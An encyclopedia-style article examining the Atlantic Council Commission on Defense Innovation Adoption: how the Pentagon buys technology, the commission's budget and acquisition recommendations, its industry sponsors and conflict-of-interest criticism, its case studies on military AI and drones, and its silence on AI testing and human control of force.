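# The Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption and Military AI

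## The commission and the Pentagon buying system it set out to change, 2022

The Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption was a panel of former US defense officials, investors and company executives that studied why the American military is slow to buy new technology. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, launched it in June 2022 and published its final report in January 2024. The commission's co-chairs were Mark Esper, secretary of defense in 2019 and 2020, and Deborah Lee James, a former secretary of the Air Force.

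Esper and James stated the central claim in their foreword to the commission's first report, by Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani (2023), *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption interim report*. They wrote that the United States "does not have an innovation problem, but rather an innovation ..." On this view, the country already leads in artificial intelligence and several other technologies with military uses, but the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) struggles to find these technologies, build them into its systems and get them to troops.

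### Requirements, budget and contract

Before troops receive a new military technology in quantity, officials must normally agree that the military needs it, find money for it, and buy it. Brendan McGarry, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes these three processes in *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (2022).

In the requirements process, a military service writes a document describing something its forces cannot do and the performance needed to fill that gap. Senior officers then approve, or "validate", the document. The joint version of this process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), dates from 2003. A council under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff managed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject. A program often needed two documents, one describing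 the gap and a later one specifying the equipment, with a study of alternatives in between.

Joint review is meant to catch mismatches between the services' equipment before anyone buys it. *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)* (Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues, 2022) describes the second battle of Fallujah in late 2004, when Army units used radios, Marines relied mainly on internet chat, and the two forces struggled to communicate.

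The Pentagon's budget process dates to 1961, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Planners set priorities, the services draw up five-year spending plans, and the comptroller turns the first year of those plans into a request that usually reaches Congress in February. Congress then passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy, and a separate appropriations act, which provides the money.

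That money comes in budget lines, each a separately funded item. The Pentagon's investment accounts had more than 1,700 of them in 2023, according to Lofgren and colleagues. Officials who want to move money from one line to another after Congress has appropriated it must "reprogram" it. At the time, congressional committees had to approve in advance any shift above $10 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever was less. On a $20 million line, the limit was therefore $4 million.

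In the acquisition process, a program executive officer runs a group of related programs, and contracting officers sign the contracts. Most contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for purchases. The Pentagon can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from that regulation. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that finds commercial technology and contracts for prototypes, relies on these agreements. DIU officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the agreements allow faster awards and attract firms that do not usually sell to the military (GAO, *Small Business Contracting*, 2021).

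### From demonstration to production

Suppose that in late June 2022 a start-up shows the Navy an AI program that picks out small boats in drone video. The company and product are invented, but the dates follow the real calendar. The demonstration goes well, and the fleet's commander wants the software on fifty ships. The software does not yet have a validated requirement, a budget line or a production contract.

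Mansouri and colleagues estimated that preparing and validating the two requirements documents took 852 days on average. At that pace, if the Navy started at once, it would finish in October 2024. The estimate relies on limited data, since the model was built on only 20 Navy documents from 2016 to 2021. The researchers could not see the documents' classified contents, so they could not separate large programs from small ones. Other evidence also suggests that the process was slow. GAO found in 2021 that none of the documents it examined had cleared review within the Joint Staff's notional 103 days, and that the Joint Staff had never measured how long reviews took. Special Operations Command, which has its own short form for urgent purchases, was much faster. In a follow-up study, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024) found that 15 of these documents took 85 days on average to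 validate.

Everyone else also had faster routes, including one for software and one for urgent needs, so 852 days probably overstates the wait for many AI products. The budget cycle is harder to avoid. By McGarry's description of the cycle, officials in June 2022 were spending the 2022 budget, following the 2023 budget through Congress, preparing the 2024 request and planning for 2025. Fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year. If the Navy manages to add the boat-spotting software to its 2024 request, money could arrive in October 2023. Waiting for the 2025 request would push that to October 2024, a little over two years after the demonstration.

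The wait doubles if the Navy waits for a validated requirement before asking for money. By October 2024 the 2026 request is nearly complete, so the software goes into the 2027 request and the money arrives in October 2026, more than four years after the demonstration. Lofgren and colleagues put the usual lag after a successful exercise at two to four years. They cite no data for that range, but the calendar alone can produce it, depending largely on whether the Navy works on the requirement and the budget together or one after the other. Even products the Pentagon picked through its own experimentation fund, the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, had to go through the regular spending plans before production could grow.

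A program executive officer who likes the software could try to reprogram money from something else. McGarry reports that defenders of the budget process argue the Pentagon can already reprogram funds, amend its requests and change its own procedures without a new law. Critics such as the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, answered in 2019 that the process still needs "two years or more in lead time". Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on the size of the purchase. A trial on two ships may fit under the reprogramming limit, but equipping fifty probably will not, and the officer then needs the consent of Congress as well as a program whose managers will give up the money.

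Meanwhile the start-up may hold a DIU prototype contract, which pays for a working version and then ends. Many firms run out of money in the "valley of death", the gap between a successful prototype and a production contract. A large contractor can cover the wait with income from other programs, while a start-up has to ask its investors to pay the engineers for two more years. Mansouri and colleagues also note that many technologies go through a new generation about every two years, so the Navy could validate a requirement for software that its maker has already replaced.

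### The commission's diagnosis

Lofgren and colleagues listed eight "enterprise challenges", and slow paperwork is only part of the list.

| Challenge | What the commission meant |
|---|---|
| Outdated research model | The Pentagon's procedures date from a time when it was the world's largest funder of research. Companies now drive many of the most important technologies. |
| Long timelines and inflexible execution | New systems often answer requirements more than ten years old, and managers struggle to add new technology within a budget year. |
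| Fewer companies | The defense industrial base shrank by 40 percent in a decade. |
| Valleys of death | Only a small percentage of research and prototypes lead to production contracts. |
| Hamstrung workforce | A culture of compliance and oversight seldom rewards sensible risks. |
| Program-centric acquisition | Officials handle requirements, money and purchases separately for hundreds of programs, and big contractors sell closed systems that are hard to update. |
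| Cumbersome reporting to Congress | Budget documents run to tens of thousands of pages in inconsistent formats. |
| Limited understanding of new technology | Many of the people who write requirements do not know what current technology can do. |

Two of these include statistics that can be checked. On the outdated research model, the commission said that the federal share of national research and development (R&D) had fallen below 20 percent by 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2022) gives a preliminary figure of 19.5 percent for that year, down from a peak of 66.8 percent in 1964. Two months after the commission's interim report, Anderson and Moris (2023) put the 2020 share at 21 percent in *Federally Funded R&D Declines as a Share of GDP and Total R&D*. The difference is small, and the share has since fallen to about 19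 percent in 2024, based on estimates in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

The federal share covers the whole government, including health and space research, so it does not measure the Pentagon's own share. It fell over those decades because business spending grew faster, not because Washington cut its research spending. Companies paid for about 87 percent of development work in 2020, while the federal government was still the largest funder of basic research. These figures support the commission's point that the Pentagon must now buy much of its technology from firms with other customers, but they do not explain why the Pentagon buys slowly.

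Lofgren and colleagues give no source for the 40 percent figure, but it resembles a count in GAO's 2021 report, which found that the number of small businesses winning Pentagon contracts fell from 42,723 in 2011 to 24,296 in 2020, a drop of 43 percent. The Department of Defense's *Small Business Strategy* (2023) cites GAO and applies the figure only to small firms. The commission applied it to the whole industrial base, as had Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, according to Marine Corps Times' *Kathleen Hicks warns of ‘substantial decline’ in defense-industrial base competition*. GAO's report supports the broader claim too, because it found that the number of larger contractors fell slightly faster.

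It is weaker as evidence that innovators were leaving. GAO counted firms with direct contracts, which left out subcontractors, and it excluded the other transaction agreements that DIU uses to bring in start-ups, but it included builders, accountants and advertising agencies. Spending on small firms rose over the same decade, to $80.5 billion in 2020. Officials and executives told GAO that the Pentagon was hard to work with, but they also blamed a government-wide policy of combining purchases into bigger contracts, which has little to do with adopting new technology.

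Other counts show a slower decline. PW Communications (2022), using its own method of classifying firms, found nearly 23 percent fewer small defense contractors in 2021 than in 2015. The decline continued into 2022. In testimony to a House committee, Schwartz (2026) cited a Bloomberg analysis in which the number of small contractors fell by 5 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2022.

### Founding, members and sponsors

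The Atlantic Council (2022) announced the commission on June 21, 2022, under a longer name, "Breaking and Remaking the US Defense Innovation System", and promised a roadmap for reform in 2023. The commission belonged to Forward Defense, a program in the council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. It was a private body with no legal powers, so it could not compel testimony or require the Pentagon to answer its proposals. It is easy to confuse with the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress created through the NDAA for 2022 to study the budget process over roughly the same period.

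The commission had 14 members, including the co-chairs. Most had held senior posts in the Pentagon or the armed forces. Robert Work had been deputy secretary of defense, Michèle Flournoy had run the Pentagon's policy office, Ellen Lord had overseen acquisition for the whole department, and James Geurts had overseen it for the Navy. Others were investors, including Josh Wolfe of the venture capital firm Lux Capital and Frank Finelli of the private equity firm Carlyle Group. The two groups overlapped. Esper, for example, was by then a partner in the venture capital firm Red Cell Partners.

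A separate class of ten "industry commissioners" came from organizations including the data-analysis company Palantir, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and the software companies Primer AI and Rebellion Defense. The launch announcement had listed company executives alongside the former officials without making this distinction.

These organizations also paid for the work. Booz Allen Hamilton was the "foundational sponsor". The other nine sponsors in April 2023 were Palantir, Primer AI, Rebellion Defense, Snowpoint Ventures, Schmidt Futures, Peraton, Applied Intuition, ACT1 Federal and Accrete AI. The commission had ten industry commissioners, one from each sponsor. Several sponsors sell AI and other software to the military, so they had a commercial interest in what the commission recommended. The final report, McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues (2024), *Atlantic Council Commission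 on Defense Innovation Adoption*, also lists the defense technology company Epirus as a sponsor.

Researchers and consultants, rather than the commissioners, wrote the reports. Eric Lofgren, a research fellow at George Mason University, drafted the first with Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies and Peter Modigliani of MITRE, a research organization that advises the government on acquisition. Lofgren left the project in February 2023 to work on acquisition for the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the NDAA. Matthew MacGregor, also of MITRE, joined for the final report. Both reports carry a notice that the analysis and the ten recommendations are the authors' alone and do not necessarily reflect the views of commissioners or sponsors. But the co-chairs, Esper and James, wrote "we recommend" in their foreword, which ties them to the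 proposals more firmly than the other twelve commissioners.

The authors relied mainly on interviews with current and former Pentagon officials, congressional staff, allied embassies in Washington, and people at universities and think tanks. It is unclear how many people they interviewed, because the final report's introduction gives "more than sixty" and its acknowledgments "more than fifty". The lower number was probably carried over from the interim report, whose acknowledgments use nearly the same wording. The final report's foreword also still calls the document "this interim report".

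## The interim report of April 2023 and its ten recommendations

The commission released its interim report on April 12, 2023, after eight months of study, according to the Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2023). It made ten recommendations to Congress and specific Pentagon officials, most of them to be carried out by the end of 2024. The budget proposals would change the most because they would let officials spend money during the year on items that Congress had not chosen when it passed the budget.

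### Moving money during the year

The commission wanted to cut the number of budget lines for research and procurement, then more than 1,700, by at least 200 a year for three years, starting with the 2024 budget. That would leave roughly 1,100. It suggested beginning with lines under $20 million, software, and work that supply-chain problems had disrupted. The services' acquisition chiefs would draw up the list and negotiate it with congressional staff before the 2024 appropriations passed.

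Merging budget lines helps because the limits on reprogramming apply to each line, as McGarry (2020) explains in *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*. If two research projects have $15 million each in separate lines, the 20 percent rule lets officials move $3 million from one to the other without asking Congress. If both projects shared a $30 million line, the threshold would not apply to moves between them, although starting or ending a program would still need approval. A program executive officer who found a better sensor mid-year could then pay for it from a lower-priority project.

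Parts of the Pentagon had merged budget lines before, though slowly. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) describes how Special Operations Command reduced its procurement lines from 36 to 26 and its research lines from 27 to 14 between 2010 and 2020. The command still gave Congress the same information. The Army removed 93 research lines over five years, about 19 a year, and worked out the changes with the appropriations committees before formally requesting them. Two hundred a year across the whole Pentagon is a much faster pace. The 2024 request was also before Congress by the time the Atlantic Council commission published its interim report, which left only a few months for that kind of negotiation.

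For moves between lines, the commission preferred to keep the $10 million threshold but let the Pentagon notify Congress of larger moves instead of waiting for approval. Congress would then have 30 days to ask for a briefing or reject the move. Prior approval would remain for items that Congress had omitted, deleted or specifically cut, for new programs above the threshold, and for moves under the "general transfer authority", a yearly permission to shift money between accounts. Alternatively, Congress could raise the threshold to $40 million or more for research lines and $100 million or more for procurement lines. Lofgren and colleagues do not say whether the 20 percent limit would disappear.

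In their example, one weapons program is behind in development and cannot yet use its procurement money, while another needs more money to speed up production. The service decides to move $50 million from the first to the second. If both programs are in the same account and have large budget lines, the three rules apply as follows.

| Rule | What the Pentagon must do | If Congress does not respond |
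|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | Send a request to four committees and wait for their approval | The money stays where it is |
| Notice rule | Notify Congress and wait 30 days | The money moves after 30 days |
| $100 million threshold | Approve the move within the service | The money moves at once, and Congress sees it in a quarterly report |

Under the existing rule, the chair and the senior minority member of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in both chambers must agree, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon then moves the lowest amount that any committee approves. If three committees approve a $50 million request in full and the fourth approves only $20 million, the service moves $20 million. The Pentagon has argued that its own review and the committees' review can together take months.

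The result would be different if the money had to move from an aircraft account to a missile account. That move would use general transfer authority, for which the commission would have kept prior approval. Speeding up production can also mean buying more weapons than Congress funded. Pentagon rules generally require prior approval for increases in quantity, whatever the sum, so a $100 million threshold might not be enough to let the Pentagon move the money without approval. The notice rule probably would allow it, since the commission left quantity increases off its list of exceptions.

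The commission also wanted to make small programs easier to begin. When officials notify Congress of a new start, they would count only that fiscal year's cost, not the cost of the entire effort.

Lofgren and colleagues presented the reprogramming changes as a return to "historical norms". There is some historical support for this on the question of notifying Congress. In 1959 the House Appropriations Committee asked the Pentagon only to report large shifts of funds. Some observers trace prior approval to a dispute in 1960, when the Air Force tried to buy extra JetStar aircraft without permission. In 1961 a House subcommittee chairman asked the Pentagon to get approval in advance.

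The dollar figures are harder to confirm. The commission put the old thresholds at $15 million for research and $40 million for procurement, but in the years that McGarry lists between 2003 and 2020, they never exceeded $10 million and $20 million. The $40 million may come from a proposal rather than an earlier rule. The Section 809 Panel (2019), which Congress set up to study defense acquisition, argued that the thresholds had not kept pace with inflation or the defense budget, and recommended $20 million for research and $40 million for procurement. The Commission on PPBE Reform later recommended $25 million and $40 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ellen Lord and Peter Levine sat on both that commission and the Atlantic Council's, which proposed $100 million for procurement.

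### Congress's control of spending

The Constitution allows the government to spend money only under appropriations made by law. Detailed budget lines let Congress decide what the Pentagon will buy, and prior approval keeps officials from changing those decisions later. Larger lines and higher approval thresholds give more of these choices to the people who run the programs.

According to McGarry, Congress added the 20 percent limit for fiscal year 2005, after reports that the Pentagon had paid for wartime needs by taking money from many smaller programs. Looser rules could therefore work against the commission's own goal, because new technology often starts in a small program, and officials could take money from a start-up's project as easily as add to it.

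A later dispute involved Esper, one of the commission's co-chairs. In 2019 the Pentagon moved $2.5 billion to build barriers on the Mexican border without asking the committees first. Two House chairmen refused the first of these transfers in writing, but the Pentagon went ahead. In February 2020, when Esper was defense secretary, it took another $3.8 billion from procurement programs for the same purpose. Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, called this "contrary to Congress's constitutional authority". Esper told the committee that the money was legally available. Congress had by then lowered the procurement threshold from $20 million to $10 million, a change that Leggieri (2024), in *Commission Recommends DOD Budget Process Overhaul*, connects to the border transfers. The commission was therefore asking Congress to loosen a rule that lawmakers had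 tightened while Esper ran the Pentagon.

The requirement for prior approval has a weak legal basis. It rests on the committees' written instructions and the Pentagon's own regulation, and the Pentagon does not consider it binding. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress veto an executive decision, so Congress may be unable to make it binding. The Pentagon usually complies anyway, partly because the same committees help decide its next budget.

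The commission answered the concern about control by noting that, under the notice rule, Congress would keep "veto authority" over any move it opposed. This is a reasonable answer for that version of the proposal, but the veto would depend on the Pentagon's cooperation, as prior approval does now, and it would not cover the alternative of higher thresholds. With a $100 million threshold, the committees would usually learn about the $50 million move afterward.

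Even the notice rule would shift work to Congress, because the committees would have to object in time instead of withholding consent. They do use their power to refuse. In fiscal year 2019 the Pentagon submitted 13 requests worth $5.9 billion for prior approval, and the committees approved $4.5 billion, refusing the rest, including some money for the new Air Force One aircraft. Thirteen requests a year seem manageable within a 30-day limit, though some cover many programs, and the Pentagon might send more if it no longer needed consent.

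The commission also proposed giving Congress better information. The Pentagon's comptroller would replace long budget justifications with six-page overviews of each line, linked to supporting details. The chief digital and artificial intelligence officer would build a searchable tool that congressional staff could use to look up current program data. The commission would consider the tool a success if staff used it for their own analysis and wanted it extended to other accounts. Such a tool could make looser rules easier to monitor. McGarry notes that the Pentagon publishes reprogramming requests as PDF files, which are hard to search and analyze.

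However, under the commission's deadlines, Congress would have loosened its control more than a year before it received all the information meant to replace that control. The commission wanted fewer budget lines and easier reprogramming in the 2024 appropriations, an early version of the tool with the 2025 request, and the shorter documents with the 2026 request.

Senate appropriators were open to part of the plan. In their report on the 2024 budget, which Leggieri quotes, they wrote that merging budget lines could save time and resources if the Pentagon did it transparently, and they told the Army to propose mergers in one of its procurement accounts. But they also defended many existing controls as responses to earlier mismanagement and cost growth, and told the Pentagon not to change the budget structure without consulting the committees.

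Robert Hale, a former Pentagon comptroller, wrote in 2019 that needs inevitably change between preparing a budget and spending it. This supports some freedom to reprogram funds, but it does not show how much is appropriate. Merging budget lines carries less risk for Congress than raising the reprogramming thresholds, because the committees can examine the new structure before they vote on it.

### Portfolios and faster requirements

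The commission's first recommendation would have five program executive officers use a portfolio model, managing requirements, money and contracts for related products together. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Special Operations Command and one defense agency would each choose an officer. A short document would set out the lasting needs of the whole portfolio, and the Joint Staff would validate it within 30 days. The officers would negotiate with appropriations staff to merge at least 20 percent of the smallest budget lines in their portfolios.

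Congress would provide at least $20 million a year to each portfolio for three years, or $300 million in total. The money would pay for staff, analytical tools and planning, not for the products. In the commission's example, an officer in charge of command-and-control systems pays for common software infrastructure, and many smaller companies then supply applications that run on it.

This could have helped the hypothetical boat-spotting start-up from 2022. If the Navy already had an approved requirement for finding small vessels, the program executive officer could buy the software under it. When a better product appeared, the officer could switch without starting a new requirements process. The commission planned to name the five portfolios by the end of 2023 and have them running by the end of 2024. It set no target for how much faster they should deliver, so the trial could meet its success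 measure without showing that the model worked.

The commission also proposed that each service choose an area where current methods were out of date and reorganize existing staff and money around it. The model was the Space Development Agency, a part of the Space Force that buys satellites in successive batches. The reorganized groups would use existing technology, have projects under way in 2024, and make their first deliveries by 2027. A leader would commit to five years in the post, and legal protections would help the work survive changes of political appointees. For the Navy, the commission suggested combining several offices that worked on unmanned systems into one autonomy organization.

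The commission also asked the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services to redesign the requirements process by September 2024. Senior leaders would step in when a software requirement took more than six months or a hardware requirement more than twelve. By comparison, Mansouri and colleagues estimated an average of 852 days for the Navy. The services would stop fixing every detail at the start and revise their requirements as users tested early versions. The commission wanted GAO to review the whole process and Congress to hold hearings on it.

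For commercial products, the commission proposed a check of military need outside JCIDS. Officials throughout the Pentagon could approve hundreds or even thousands of products without sending each one to the Joint Staff. This would suit AI software that already works and needs little further development. However, different services might approve products that cannot share data, a problem joint review exists partly to prevent. The commission intended its portfolio documents to include common standards, but it did not explain how officials doing a quick commercial check would enforce them.

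DIU would help the services find these products. The commission asked Congress to make DIU report directly to the deputy secretary of defense within six months of passing the law, and to give it enough staff and money to work across the Pentagon with start-ups and investors. In one example, the Marine Corps needs planning software and DIU finds three suppliers. DIU learns from a venture capital firm that one supplier uses chip components from China, so it looks for a replacement. The proposed change in reporting was partly out of date on publication because DIU had recently begun reporting to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, according to Inside Defense.

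### Grants, private capital and production

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) awards pay small firms to study and develop new technology. The commission wanted to let firms with more than 50 percent venture capital backing compete for them, as well as publicly traded companies that count as small businesses. It argued that software firms often depend on investors because skilled engineers are their largest cost. Firms that did well in the first phase could also move directly to the third, where the Pentagon can award production contracts of any size without another competition.

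To help firms get from development to production, the commission wanted the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to try the Air Force's Strategic Funding Increase program (STRATFI) within 12 months. A company could receive up to $60 million: $15 million from SBIR funds, $15 million from the military office that wanted its product, and up to $30 million from private investors. Requiring a military customer and private investors to commit their own funds would give some evidence of demand.

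The Office of Strategic Capital, which tries to attract private investment to defense technology, would run smaller trials in quantum technology, biotechnology or advanced materials. It would direct $15 million of outside capital to each service's research organization, and the service would add up to 25 percent. Lofgren and colleagues do not explain what return the investors would receive.

The commission also proposed raising the threshold for applying cost accounting standards to at least $100 million. These federal rules govern how contractors measure their costs and charge them to government contracts, and the commission considered the cost of complying with them the biggest barrier to entering the defense market. It gave no data for that claim. Both this change and the wider access to grants could benefit companies like the commission's own sponsors. The commission also asked for faster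 security clearances and a better website for finding contracts.

The commission wanted to shift more than $20 billion from research to procurement, the largest sum in the report. Its aim was to restore the ratio of 1990 to 2019, when research received 39 percent of the combined money and procurement 61 percent. It reasoned that private companies already lead in most of the 14 technologies the Pentagon considers critical, so the military should spend less on developing technology and more on buying it. A larger market for finished products would also attract investors. The report does not identify which research the Pentagon should cut.

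The ratio is also a poor measure of how much software the military adopts. The Commission on PPBE Reform describes a 2023 update to an Air Force accounting system. Financial managers and lawyers had to decide which parts added new capability, and so needed research funds, and which were maintenance. Under a pilot program, some software projects can use research funds alone for development, delivery and upkeep. The Pentagon could therefore put much more AI software into use while the procurement share of its budget fell.

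The commission set numerical targets for new suppliers, while many of the report's other success measures require only an unspecified increase or a new procedure. It wanted the number of new companies in the defense industrial base to grow by 5 percent, reversing a recent decline of 5 percent a year, and at least ten nontraditional companies to win contracts worth more than $50 million each. These targets would show whether new firms were getting substantial work.

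Finally, the commission proposed a $250 million fund for technology that had succeeded in military exercises, especially if it would help deter China. The fund would support no more than five products, and the money would go directly to an acquisition office within 180 days of an exercise. In the commission's example, a company demonstrates a group of small underwater surveillance drones in 2024, receives a first production contract within 60 days, and delivers the drones to the Navy in 2025.

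The fund would address the wait that the boat-spotting start-up faced after its demonstration. Congress would have to approve the money before it knew which products the Pentagon would choose, but the $250 million cap would limit that risk. A product that worked would still need regular funding after this money ran out, so the Navy would have to begin the ordinary budget process while it was using the fund.

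## Reactions in 2023 and the final report of January 2024

On June 23, 2023, 13 technology executives and investors wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to endorse all ten of the commission's recommendations. They included the chief executives of the defense technology companies Anduril and Applied Intuition, and partners at venture capital firms such as Founders Fund and Kleiner Perkins. They singled out four proposals:

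- more staff and money for DIU
- wider access to small-business grants and private capital
- more spending on procurement, with lighter accounting rules
- the $250 million fund for products that had succeeded in exercises

These four would bring money to technology companies most directly. The executives did not single out the changes to the rules on budget lines and reprogramming, although those rules largely determine how long a company waits for money after a successful demonstration.

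Two of the signatories, Mark Brunner of Primer AI and Doug Philippone of Snowpoint Ventures, were also industry commissioners, which the letter did not mention. Executives from Palantir and Applied Intuition, two more of the commission's sponsors, also signed, as did a partner at Lux Capital, commissioner Josh Wolfe's firm. The letter is good evidence that technology companies wanted these changes, but it was not an independent endorsement.

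### Conflicts of interest

In July 2023 Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, criticized the letter and the interim report. In *Weapons firms, donors tied to industry-friendly Atlantic Council report*, the magazine calculated that the industry commissioners' firms had given the Atlantic Council between $810,000 and $1,625,000 in the previous year. It counted nine industry commissioners, while Lofgren and colleagues list ten. The total covers gifts to the whole council, so it does not show how much the commission cost or who paid what share.

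The magazine argued that the same firms would benefit from the grant, procurement and accounting proposals. It objected that the accounting rules help restrain contractors, and that Palantir and Applied Intuition would both count toward the commission's target of ten large contracts for "nontraditional" companies.

Responsible Statecraft also pointed to ties with older contractors. Esper had lobbied for Raytheon and James had been an executive at SAIC, and both companies donate to the Atlantic Council. Mark Thompson of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the magazine that money from defense companies "compromises independence, despite protests to the contrary".

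Richard Davidson, an Atlantic Council spokesperson, replied that donors generally have to accept the council's independence and that the authors alone decided what the report recommended. He added that the commission needed the practical knowledge of people who had worked in government and industry. That is a fair reason to include people who have sold software to the Pentagon, but it does not explain why their employers should also pay for the study.

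The evidence shows that the sponsors and the commission had shared interests and that the commission disclosed its sponsors, but not that sponsors dictated the text. The magazine cited no draft or email in which a sponsor asked for a change. Its closest precedent is from 2014, when the council worked with FedEx to promote a trade deal and produced a report that closely matched the company's lobbying. Some of the proposals also had support from bodies without corporate sponsors, such as Congress's Section 809 Panel, which had recommended changes to the cost accounting rules years earlier.

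### Eight case studies

Lofgren and colleagues had promised a final report in September 2023 with a broader set of reforms. The commission published it on January 16, 2024, with the same ten recommendations, a list of steps that Congress and the Pentagon had taken since April, and eight case studies. James said the cases show "how success can be achieved even within the current system", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

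Three of the cases depend heavily on AI or autonomy. The first concerns the Navy's Fifth Fleet, which patrols the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. The fleet had too few ships to watch for smugglers, drone attacks and harassment of merchant vessels, so it set up Task Force 59 to combine unmanned boats and other sensors with AI. Whitney McNamara, who co-wrote the report, told Federal News Network that the fleet began with this operational problem, not with a decision to buy drones.

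The task force could not get ordinary funding to buy equipment, so it paid companies to provide the equipment, updates and maintenance as a service. Acquisition rules also kept it from buying or renting drones, so it paid for data instead. DIU helped it find suppliers. McNamara and colleagues write that the service model saved millions of dollars, but they give no contract value or calculation.

In January 2023 the fleet's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, declared the task force operational. McNamara and colleagues call this "initial" operational capability, but the headline of the news article they cite uses "full". By then the task force had logged more than 35,000 hours of unmanned operations and tried more than 20 technologies. These figures do not show how many smugglers the fleet caught because of the drones, or how often the AI flagged the wrong boat.

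In the second case, Air Force Special Operations Command wanted teams of drones that could work together in complicated surroundings and warn troops of threats. The Air Force's innovation office and its research laboratory invited several vendors to flight demonstrations. At a five-day event at Camp Roberts in California, drones used onboard software to avoid obstacles and report on the area around them.

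One start-up then won a $60 million contract through STRATFI, the Air Force program that combines government and private money. McNamara and colleagues do not name the company, but they mention its V-BAT drones, which Shield AI makes. The start-up raised venture capital for the award, so the government may have paid as little as $30 million. When the commission published its final report, the command's operators were already using the company's drones. But the company was still preparing the most demanding part of the technology, teams of V-BATs that can work in places without GPS or communications, and planned to deploy them the following year.

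The third case began in 2017, when US Northern Command, which helps defend North America, asked DIU for software that could combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders compare their options. Large official programs had not met the need. DIU used an other transaction agreement and asked vendors to work with live tracking data instead of writing long proposals. The winning company also invested its own money and improved each version using feedback from the command's staff. McNamara and colleagues do not name the company, but Hypergiant (2023) announced that it had won the contract to continue this work.

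That contract moved the software into a larger Air Force command-and-control program in July 2023. McNamara and colleagues put its value at $61 million over three years, but SatNews' *Hypergiant awarded million$$ USAF Contract to deliver JERICO2* (2023) describes that figure as a "potential total value", so the company may receive less. The next month, a private equity firm announced that it was buying the company. McNamara and colleagues write that the company's current product uses AI to generate recommendations, but they do not report how often these are right.

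Six years passed between the request and the larger contract, though Northern Command's staff used early versions in the meantime. The joint requirements process, which the commission wanted commercial products to avoid, also helped. The council that ran it made room for the new software by telling the Air Force program to retire the older system. SAIC, James's former employer, had a $112 million contract to integrate software for the same program, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ABMS moves forward on cloud-based C2*. The case study does not mention this. The connection is distant, since James left SAIC before becoming Air Force secretary.

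The other five cases have less to do with AI. In one, the Army and DIU chose a small reconnaissance drone after considering more than 30 companies, and the project was to deliver more than 1,000 systems in under three years. Three cases come from one Navy information technology office, which replaced a 500-page requirements document with ten pages and awarded some contracts eight months faster. The last is about a small company whose device counts the rounds a rifle has fired. The company waited two years for the Army to choose the maker of its new rifle, and the authors use that wait to argue for bridge funding.

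The cases were chosen because they were successes, which is a basic weakness in the evidence for the recommendations. The report does not include how many similar projects failed, or how comparable products fared under the ordinary rules. The results are mostly contracts won, money raised and time saved, with little on whether the products helped troops do their jobs.

Rebellion Defense, one of the commission's own sponsors, could have provided a useful comparison. It raised $150 million from investors and reached a valuation of $1 billion, according to the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*. In 2023 it failed to win Pentagon funding for an AI tool meant to help troops spot threats, and its chief executive, Chris Lynch, resigned, though the commission's final report still lists him in that post and as an industry commissioner. The Quincy Institute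 blames mismanagement and unfulfilled promises. A case study could have examined whether slow buying also contributed, or whether the Pentagon was right to turn the product down.

The cases also provide little support for the budget proposals. None is presented as an example of merging budget lines, shortening budget documents or copying the Space Development Agency. The one labeled as support for easier reprogramming describes a Navy office that merged its budget accounts. Because all eight happened under the existing rules, they are better evidence that determined officials can succeed under those rules than that Congress needs to change the law. James answered that such successes are "rare", which may well be true, but eight selected examples cannot show how often they happen.

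### AI testing and human control

Both of the commission's reports discuss AI mainly as something the Pentagon should buy faster. One example in the interim report is software to drive Army supply vehicles on American bases. Testing gets three brief mentions: portfolios should share testing facilities, acquisition staff should be trained in it, and a working group should study how it fits into the path from prototype to production. The final report adds that the Army put five drones through "rigorous testing" and that the Air Force used flight demonstrations to measure what autonomous drones could do.

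Neither report discusses human control over the use of force, how accurate an AI system should be before troops rely on it, who should retest it after an update, or who is responsible for its errors.

They also leave out the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, three months before the interim report. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Even a commission concerned only with speed had reason to examine those reviews, because they are a step between a prototype and its use. The policy is still contentious. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon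 and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

These omissions can reasonably be defended because the commission was studying how the Pentagon buys technology of all kinds, including satellites and rifle parts, and other offices are responsible for testing and weapons policy. However, several of its sponsors sold AI to the military, so it had access to people who knew how such systems fail. Its proposals also affect testing. In its underwater-drone example, the first production contract comes within 60 days of an exercise.

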